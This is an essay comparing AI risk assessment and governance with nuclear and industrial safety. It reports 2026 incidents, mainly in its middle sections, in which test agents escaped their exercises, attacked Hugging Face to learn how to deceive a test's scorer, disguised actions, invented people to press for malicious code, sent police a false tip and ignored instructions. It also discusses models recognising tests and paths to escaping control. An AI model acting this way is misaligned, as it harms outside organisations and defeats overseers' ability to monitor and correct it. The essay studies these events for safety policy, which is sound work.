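Common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards, is the ordinary case when the safeguards are copies of one model. Suppose a company uses three copies to check an agent's actions, and each copy misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same action once in a billion. But if a tenth of each copy's misses come from a fault that all three share, all three miss the same action at least once in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often. One copy can still sometimes catch another's mistake, because the copies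 receive different text and their output is partly random. A checker built by a different company would probably help more, unless both companies trained their models on much the same data.

The maximum damage from an AI model is also harder to calculate. WASH-740 could calculate a worst case of 3,400 deaths from a reactor accident because the amount of radioactive material in the reactor was known. The harm an AI model could do depends on how many copies are running, what they can access and how people use them. These factors do not make the harm infinite, but engineers cannot determine its maximum from the model's design.

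The last difference is the most serious for a method built on lists of failures because, as Wisakanto and colleagues note, an AI system can discover and exploit failures that its designers never thought of. An agent can do this just by persisting in a task that someone gave it, even if it has no desires of its own. Sabotage is a closer nuclear precedent. The NRC specifies what kind of attacker a plant must be able to resist, rather than assigning a failure rate to an intelligent attacker.

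### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* runs without a catastrophe, and each run has the same independent chance *p* of causing one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly ask how high *p* could be before a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After a million clean runs, a developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below three in a million per run. At a billion runs a year, that limit allows up to 3,000 catastrophes a year. The developer would need three billion clean runs to lower that limit to one a year, and 300 billion to lower it to one a century.

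The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the record alone is not enough to establish this. A developer who claims a much lower rate therefore has to support the claim with an understanding of the model.

Even the limit of three in a million assumes that the runs are independent. If the million runs consist of 1,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times, and the task determines whether the agent does something dangerous, the developer has only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit rises to three in 1,000. Agents that can communicate are even less independent, because one may pass a dangerous idea to the rest.

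The runs must also resemble future use. An old model's record applies to a new model only as far as the two are alike, and nobody can measure that reliably. Wasil and colleagues also cite evidence that models can sometimes recognise a test. If a model behaves differently when it recognises one, more tests of the same kind will not correct the error. In most tests, testers also deliberately withhold the means to do great harm, so a test without a catastrophe may only show that the agent could not have caused one.

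### Attempts to apply the older methods

Perrow's theory of normal accidents was among the first to attract AI researchers. Matthijs Maas (2018), in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"*, argued that even narrow AI systems are prone to such accidents. These systems are opaque and often connected to others, so an error can spread before anyone notices. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, expected the danger to grow as different algorithms interacted directly, and thought an accident would eventually happen.

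In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) added that reactors and rockets have had disasters even though engineers understand the physics behind them, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of AI. They described a programming error at the AI company OpenAI that reversed the sign of a model's reward. Overnight, the model learned to write the kind of text its human raters liked least.

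These papers share a weakness of Perrow's theory, which predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often. They are more useful as advice about design. For example, a company can loosen the coupling by having a person approve an agent's riskier actions, although this loses some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

Wisakanto and colleagues tried to quantify the risk from advanced AI with a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Assessors begin with a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions at every step. Because data are scarce, they place each likelihood and severity in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, instead of giving a single figure.

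Broad ranges convey uncertainty more honestly than the single figures in WASH-1400, but the uncertainty compounds with each step. If a path to disaster has five steps and each probability could lie anywhere in a tenfold range, the highest possible result is 100,000 times the lowest. The main benefit may be that outsiders can see which assumption they disagree with.

Wasil and colleagues proposed that regulators set a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and that developers prove in advance that they will stay below that limit. They call this "affirmative safety". The proof would draw on a model's behaviour, internal workings and training. In one suggested test, honest and deceptive models give identical answers, and the developer must use only their internal workings to tell which are deceptive. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research of this kind had not yet produced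 findings that would greatly strengthen a safety argument.

One limit, suggested as an illustration, is a 1-in-100,000 chance of AI escaping human control and possibly causing extinction. The limit has no stated time period. If it applied to each new model and companies released 50 models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year. Even a single 1-in-100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths.

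Borrowing an existing limit does not solve the problem. Extending the British limit for large accidents to the world's population would require an accident that kills everyone to be rarer than one in 800 billion a year. No test or calculation could show that an accident is that rare. Wasil and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10 to 25 per cent. That is at least 10,000 times the limit Wasil and colleagues suggest, though it is a personal judgement, like those in the AEC's poll of reactor experts.

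### Who sets the limit

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend the limits inherited from nuclear engineering and object that AI companies are abandoning them. Their main concern is military use. They argue that companies invoke a race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify choosing their own limits, or none. They read Chauncey Starr as saying that, in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and elected institutions should decide whether it is acceptable.

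Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the companies of changing the meaning of established terms. A safety case traditionally shows that a system used in a defined setting meets a limit that somebody else has already set. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead used the case to help set the limit. Other companies proposed to show that a model would not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or giving a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective equipment. At the strictest level, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

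Their objection to companies setting their own limits is strong, because a company that profits from a model should not also decide how many deaths are acceptable. But they overstate the role of broad democratic deliberation when they say it largely determined American safety limits. The AEC withheld its own estimates from the public, and Starr used death rates to infer which risks people accepted, without asking them.

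It is also hard to show that a model meets a numerical limit on its failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent trials without a failure. That is feasible for a narrow task and a fixed model, but not for every use of a model that changes every few months. Khlaaf and Myers West can answer that nobody should put a model in charge of anything critical without this evidence. That is a good answer for weapons and power stations, but it helps less with an agent that leaves the setting in which its developer assessed it.

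Developers have mostly set limits in terms of what a model can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of capability in fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind similarly uses "critical capability levels". These work somewhat like the storage thresholds in the Seveso directive. Crossing a threshold shows that a serious accident is possible, but not how often to expect one. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that the companies' categories are too coarse and open to loose interpretation, but testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

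### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation on cybersecurity problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

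The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a separate case on 28 July. It had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models that had internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside the exercise, across ten runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval.

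Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases that companies disclosed themselves, including these and one at Meta.

It is tempting to turn AISI's figures into a rate. Its report gives the number of runs for the two models involved, from which one can work out the following:

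| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the 122 runs were independent, the overall rate would be 8 per cent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 15 per cent. But the real uncertainty is wider, because one agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. The last row also does not show that the other models never take such actions. Even if they were a single system, 44 runs without any would be consistent with a rate of up to 7 per cent.

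The Hugging Face attack is an even clearer case of dependence. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. Of the 533 agents active on it during the main phase of the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. When estimating a rate, this is closer to one event with 700 participants than to 700 separate events, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima resulted from one tsunami.

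### What the incidents show about causes

The evidence is better about causes than about rates. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a previously unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one.

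This suggests that agents are more likely to break rules when they cannot succeed within them. AISI suspected this too, because faulty instructions had led some agents to treat the exercise as impossible unless they went beyond its scope. But AISI also found agents doing this in runs where they had everything they needed, so impossible tasks are not the whole explanation.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could deceive it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their method as well. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some earlier cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to try it again.

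This partly fits Perrow's account of accidents, since OpenAI provided a shared service so that agents could install software, and the agents used it to communicate. But as at Three Mile Island, people had seen a warning. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. When OpenAI's security staff repaired the shared service in early July, those in charge did not know what the messages meant. OpenAI later calculated that its existing monitoring system, which it had not applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

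Outside investigators could learn more, but only with enough time and access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit did not cover the company's earlier training incidents. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a research organisation. The Decoder reports that METR wants inquiries to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

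### Severity and test conditions

Nobody is known to have died or been injured in any of these incidents, so, like Three Mile Island, they carry no weight in an assessment based on deaths. The agents at Hugging Face obtained a limited amount of private data and gained control of some servers. AISI found no real-world harm, partly because a volunteer maintaining the software project rejected the malicious code. AISI also warned that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

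The tests are a poor guide to ordinary use because both OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do, and had set them tasks that involved hacking. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure could be over 100 times lower when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers use. AISI said it could not tell how likely such behaviour was outside tests.

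The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Ordinary users give agents far more varied tasks than a laboratory does, and a rare failure could recur across a very large number of runs. Companies also use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so the conditions in these tests, though unusual for customers, were not unusual for the companies.

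### What has come to light since October

Some incidents disclosed later look less like cybersecurity exercises. On 9 October Anthropic said that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). A week later OpenAI disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

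On 18 November OpenAI described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI suspected that training meant to protect models from malicious instructions hidden in the text they read had caused this. If so, a safety measure created a new hazard, as the loose piece of zirconium did in the Fermi reactor.

Public reports of AI agent incidents are too incomplete to provide an accident rate. The security company Manifold listed 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, so any count for recent months is probably too low. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent named the exact model and version. Nobody has published the total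 number of runs among which the 59 incidents occurred. A rising count could mean that agents are becoming more dangerous, that people are using them more, or that companies are looking harder for incidents.

### Whether near misses predict a catastrophe

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees the incidents as a sign of a much larger problem. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes him telling a conference in November 2026 that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and could easily spread from computer networks to financial markets. He asked how people could permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves. OpenAI itself called the July attack a "warning shot".

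Others see a more limited problem. In 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed fears about autonomous models as speculative. The incidents have since weakened that part of their argument, because the July agents coordinated an attack that no person had ordered. But agents that cheat on a test are still very far from killing everyone. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls such cheating "genie behavior", like that of a servant who grants a wish in an unwelcome way.

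Industrial safety has had a version of this dispute for decades. In 1931 the insurance manager Herbert Heinrich claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many companies concluded that reducing small accidents would prevent large ones. But small accidents are good evidence about large ones only when both have the same causes. BP's Texas City refinery showed the danger of assuming they do. A review led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found in 2007 that BP had relied too heavily on injury rates, which measured slips and falls but not the danger of an explosion.

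One can apply this test to AI by dividing a catastrophe into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents have a one in ten chance of escaping their developer's control, a one in 100 chance of then avoiding shutdown, and a one in 1,000 chance of then getting the means to kill on a vast scale. The chance of all three is one in a million. If the July attack shows that the first step is almost certain, that chance rises only to about one in 100,000. Most of the safety comes from the later steps, and the incidents provide little direct evidence about them.

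But the steps may share a cause. A more capable model might be better at escaping, hiding and acquiring dangerous means, so all three chances could rise together. If escape is nearly certain and the other two chances rise tenfold, the total is one in 1,000. Some evidence links the first two steps. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, agents had disguised some of their actions. The disguises were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, but the same methods could mislead human investigators. No incident has given similar evidence about the third step.

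The incidents therefore justify a higher estimate of the chance that agents will evade control, and a smaller, much less certain increase in the estimated chance of extinction. Further incidents would be more informative if they happened despite safeguards that had worked before. If impossible tasks and missing monitors were the main causes of the July attack, such incidents should happen in a smaller share of runs as companies fix those faults. If capability was the main cause, more capable models should start to get past the fixes too. The agent that wrote the email scripts did so after OpenAI had tightened its safeguards, but it never ran them, and a single case is not enough to show which explanation is right.

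## Applying post-accident institutions to AI developers

After the incidents of July 2026, several people proposed that AI developers copy the institutions other industries had created after accidents. Because these institutions already exist, describing a copy is easier than reproducing the conditions that made them work, such as a regulator that could close a plant.

### Peer review among rivals

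In September 2026 David Victor, who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times for an AI version of INPO. He treats learning about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them as a separate job from imposing binding rules and penalties. INPO does the teaching, and Victor thinks the big AI companies could set up their own body for this. He would start with those working in the United States, because a few companies control most of the market for the most capable models. Waiting would make agreement harder, as more companies in more countries learn to build such models.

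In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj calls AI developers hostages of one another, a phrase Joseph Rees used about nuclear companies. Bhardwaj warns that if one developer pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow.

The utilities Rees described depended on each other in a different way than AI companies do. An American utility in 1979 mostly sold electricity in its own region, so it gained nothing by being less careful than utilities elsewhere, and it could lose a great deal if one of them had an accident. AI companies also share a reputation, but they compete for the same customers, and one that skips a safety test may release its model first.

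Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five companies, and each can spend $1 billion on safety. Each company that does so lowers by one percentage point the chance of an accident that would cost every company $50 billion. A company that acts alone pays $1 billion to reduce its own expected losses by $500 million, so it has no financial reason to do it. But its spending reduces the five companies' total expected losses by $2.5 billion. All five would therefore gain from an agreement to spend the money, but each would gain even more by breaking the agreement while the others kept it. A peer review body could help them detect cheating, but it would also need some way to punish companies that cheat.

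Trade secrets are another obstacle. INPO borrows engineers from its members, but Victor expects few AI companies to lend their key employees. He would hire engineers directly, and thinks enough of the best ones are worried about AI to staff such a body. That would solve the staffing problem, but an inspector who learned how one company trains its models would still know it when visiting the next. The companies could start by sharing accounts of how agents escaped their controls, the kind of warning that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. These accounts need not reveal much about how the companies build their models.

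AI developers do not yet face a threat like the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission poses to nuclear operators. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government can no longer credibly threaten to intervene. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Without a regulator behind it, an AI industry body would be less like INPO than like the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which did not get TEPCO to prepare for the tsunami.

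Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, according to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that such a body test the most powerful models before release and get most of its money from industry. The companies hope to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

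An industry body for AI developers without government backing would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. Most American brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. An AI company could leave a voluntary body if it disliked a test result.

CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, but his worry is reasonable. Three large companies could choose tests that only large companies can afford, and without a public supervisor nobody could overrule them.

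### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about whether a company monitors all its own uses of a model or how it responds to alarming behaviour. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports the argument.

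Anthropic first chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR will publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

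The evaluators' independence is uncertain. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators says in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money.

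Control over publication may matter even more than funding. INPO can keep its grades secret because it has other ways to pressure a company, including calling the NRC. An AI evaluator has no regulator to call, so it can do little about a company that ignores its findings except publish them.

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, although their chief executives had promised the opposite. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at two companies at once. It would also prevent them from comparing companies, which is one of the main benefits of peer review. Anthropic disputes Reuters' account of its talks. It says evaluators it already knows decide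 what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it removes only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose that it has made major cuts.

Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive company information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Colleagues who believe this claim may avoid evaluators even if it is false.

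*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, in Global Security Mag, quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who objects that METR's team at Anthropic is too small: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The NRC keeps only two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, so six is not an absurd number. But those inspectors check the plant against detailed written requirements with the support of a large agency, while METR's six researchers have to design many of their own tests as well as read the company's records.

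### The White House accord

Six companies have promised the US government that they will hire outside auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the companies and the government set on 3 December:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
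|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for stopping models from entering other systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The deadline for hiring an auditor therefore comes a month before the deadline for having standards. A financial auditor can tell investors whether a company broke accounting rules that someone else wrote, but an AI auditor may be able to say only whether a company followed its own. The accord could still be useful if the six sets of standards become public, because outsiders could then ask why one company omits a control that the other five consider necessary. But no company has to pay a penalty for missing a deadline.

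### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI said developers should make a safety case before a frontier training run. In October, a former safety lead at the company went further, calling on governments to regulate AI as they do nuclear plants.

Britain's offshore safety cases constrained operators because an operator could not run a platform until the Health and Safety Executive accepted its case. No government body in the United States has that power over AI training, so a developer that writes and approves its own safety case is mainly committing to keep better records.

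Evaluators could do part of the regulator's work, though they could not stop the training. Apollo Research proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that a developer publish specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them true or false. Nancy Leveson objects that people who write safety cases look for evidence that the system is safe. The proposal answers this well by giving evaluators the job of looking for evidence that it is unsafe.

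A developer also knows little about a model before training it. The designer of an oil platform can calculate how its walls will resist a fire, but nobody can reliably predict everything a larger model will be able to do. A safety case written before training can therefore cover mostly the developer's own controls, such as how it will isolate the model, who will read the alarms and what result would make it stop. Such a case would still be valuable, since OpenAI had not applied its existing monitoring system to the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Evidence about the model itself would have to come later, before the developer used it internally and again before release.

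*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that paperwork can hide a danger. It cites research that found people in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could also follow procedures while overlooking such knowledge, by choosing claims that are easy to prove.

### Reporting and investigating incidents

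The outside report on the Hugging Face attack set a useful precedent, and METR is now investigating Anthropic's breaches. But these investigators depend on the companies for access, whereas the US Chemical Safety Board can investigate an explosion without the chemical company's permission.

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes making the system compulsory in the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would argue in a "national security case", a type of safety case, that the model does not threaten national security. The developer might claim, for example, that the model cannot help a technically skilled person without security expertise to find and exploit a software flaw. An incident would be any event that weakens such a claim.

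This definition includes near misses. If a customer discovers that the model can exploit the flaw after all, the developer must report an incident even though nobody has attacked anything. The developer would have 24 hours from the discovery to notify a government agency, whereas companies have recently taken a median of 70 days to disclose incidents publicly. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, examine the model and the company's documents, and then require changes at every relevant developer. The warning from Davis-Besse never reached other plants because nobody had and used the power to require changes at all of them.

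Ortega's proposal has an important gap. It deals with models that companies have released to the public, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were in an internal test. He notes that companies could in principle write the same kind of case for internal use. Any new law ought to require them to do so.

Linking incidents to claims also creates a bad incentive, because a company that claims little has little to report. The agency would need to set a minimum list of claims. Employees might also become less frank with the agency, since it would both investigate accidents and impose costly changes. American aviation divides this work between the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which makes the rules.

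Altman has called accidents "unavoidable" with any new technology and said that the industry should report them openly. Companies do now disclose some incidents, but voluntary reporting penalises honesty. If two companies each have ten incidents, the one that discloses all ten looks worse than the one that discloses two. A legal duty to report would make the comparison fairer if the agency receiving the reports could check company records.

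### Compulsory insurance

Trout wants developers to be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. As in the American nuclear system, liability would be strict, exclusive and capped, and the law would require developers to buy insurance for it.

One of his reasons is the winner's curse. Suppose several companies estimate the danger of a new kind of model and make different mistakes. The company that underestimates the danger most will probably invest the most and move fastest, so the leading developer is likely to be too optimistic. An insurance premium makes that developer pay according to the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of its own.

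Trout also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Without a long record of claims to set prices from, they would have to study how disasters could happen and inspect AI developers. The possible losses are so large that insurers would have to pool their money. Since they would then not be competing, they could share the cost of safety research or of lobbying for stricter rules. American nuclear insurers work in a similar way and employ engineers to inspect plants.

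The comparison is weaker for pricing. If a possible loss is $200 billion, the expected cost is $200 million a year at an annual chance of one in 1,000, but $2 million at one in 100,000. Nobody can currently say which chance is closer to the truth for a particular AI model. An insurer might charge for the higher risk, refuse to sell the policy, or exclude many kinds of loss from it. Nuclear insurers also faced great uncertainty, but each reactor was a separate machine. If thousands of businesses use copies of one AI model, a single fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week.

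It is also less clear who should pay. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant day to day exclusively liable, which protects the company that designed the reactor. Trout would make the AI developer liable, even though a developer is more like the reactor's designer. He argues that users can do less to prevent harm as a model becomes more autonomous. That is plausible for an agent that departs from its instructions, but if a power company connects a model to its control room without any safeguards, making the developer exclusively liable would protect the power company from having to pay.

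Kierans and colleagues stress that capping liability does not limit the damage. Trout accepts that insurance cannot replace regulation, and would have the government cover losses too large to insure. Neither insurance nor government cover would help with the very worst outcomes, because there might be nobody left to compensate.

AI developers may already face more liability than they expect. Kierans and colleagues point to an American case from 1932, in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by sending it out without a working radio receiver, although many tugs had none. The radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could use the same reasoning against an AI company that ignored a cheap and well-known safeguard, even if its competitors ignored it too. Courts may therefore give voluntary safety standards some legal force by treating them as evidence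 of what a reasonable company would have done.

### Waiting for an AI Chernobyl

All these proposals need political support, which some people expect only after a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2025 that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the danger, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025).

A year later, Hinton told the Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," as quoted in NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon*. He thought humanity could recover, and that the event would make world leaders other than Trump pay attention. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explains that he had in mind an AI-assisted attack on a power system, or a failure that disrupted the financial system for a week. He later compared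 the Hugging Face incident to Three Mile Island, according to the Bulgarian site Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*.

Hinton's forecast can at least be proved wrong, if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2027. UNIAN's *На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль* cites an October 2026 Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for a first AI disaster followed by harsh restrictions. According to the same report, specialists expected the disaster within six to 12 months, which is similar to Hinton's timing. These forecasts are opinions rather than estimates based on past events.

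Past shocks, such as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, have sometimes made large reforms possible. Hatz describes a larger shock, the atomic bomb, which led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider giving an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. This idea would normally have seemed naive. The American version, the Baruch Plan, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. After a shock, governments can take a radical proposal seriously and still not adopt it, especially if one country would benefit most.

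People also have to agree on what caused the disaster. Everyone knew what had destroyed Hiroshima, but AI's role in a disaster may be unclear. Futurism reports that an American strike killed more than 160 people at an Iranian primary school in early 2026, and that the US military has refused to say whether it used AI to plan the attack. If hackers use an AI agent to black out a city, some people will blame the agent while others blame the hackers or the power company's weak defences.

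The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge fears the opposite reaction. He compares a possible AI disaster to the fire that destroyed the airship Hindenburg in 1937, which he says ended the world's interest in airships. Aeroplanes were already overtaking airships, so the fire may only have hastened their decline. But the pollution deaths that followed nuclear closures show that abandoning a useful technology can also kill people. If a frightened government banned AI systems that detect disease well, the patients who died as a result would be as hard to identify as the victims of German coal smoke.

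A disaster could also produce rules against the wrong danger. After a blackout, governments would probably concentrate on cyberattacks, and the new rules might do nothing to stop someone from using AI to design a virus. Governments might also rely on the largest companies to write the rules quickly, which would strengthen Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

The first serious accident may also be too large to learn from. Suppose that only accidents above a certain size lead to reform, and that humanity could not recover from an accident 1,000 times that size. Nobody knows how quickly AI accidents become rarer as they get larger. If each tenfold increase in size makes them ten times rarer, the chance that the first accident above the threshold is unrecoverable is one in 1,000. If each tenfold increase only halves their frequency, the chance is one in eight.

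Even this calculation assumes that large AI accidents are bigger versions of small ones. A model that could hide its intentions until it was likely to succeed might cause no medium-sized accidents at all. However, less capable models come first, and they should make clumsy attempts before a later model makes a skilful one. The agents of July 2026, for example, left plenty of evidence. But if developers train their models only to avoid the attempts they can detect, they may remove the warning signs without removing the danger.

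Postponing reform until a disaster makes it popular would therefore be reckless. The Hugging Face attack revealed several faults that companies could fix without waiting for a worse attack. Victor doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to make companies regulate themselves properly. If he is right, the obstacle is competition between companies, and a larger accident would overcome it only by making carelessness more damaging to a company than losing the race.

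### What the nuclear comparison can do

Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear analogy that do not require AI to resemble a reactor or a bomb. Researchers can use nuclear concepts, such as deterrence, to describe how the two technologies differ. They can also learn which nuclear policies failed, or worked only under conditions that AI lacks. Finally, the analogy makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once considered equally ambitious ones for nuclear technology.

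Of these, learning which conditions AI lacks is the most useful for judging the proposals above. Many researchers in Hatz's review criticise the idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because inspectors can count and measure uranium much more easily than software. The failed comparison led some of them to a better idea, which is to monitor the specialised chips that developers use to train models. Similarly, comparing AI companies with nuclear utilities shows that a peer review body for AI would need something to replace both the regulator and the utilities' regional monopolies.

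Making bold proposals respectable is less valuable, since a historic proposal can still be bad. Researchers can also draw the wrong lesson from a single case, because nobody can rerun nuclear history to find out which institutions mattered.

Hatz's review cannot show how useful the analogy is overall, because it included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI. It left out any that studied the comparison and concluded that it offered no useful lessons. Some of the 43 works also reach conclusions that someone who simply copied nuclear institutions would miss. In one model of a technology race, spending on safety can increase the danger by encouraging companies to release immature systems sooner. Embedded evaluators could have that effect if a company treated their presence as permission to move faster.
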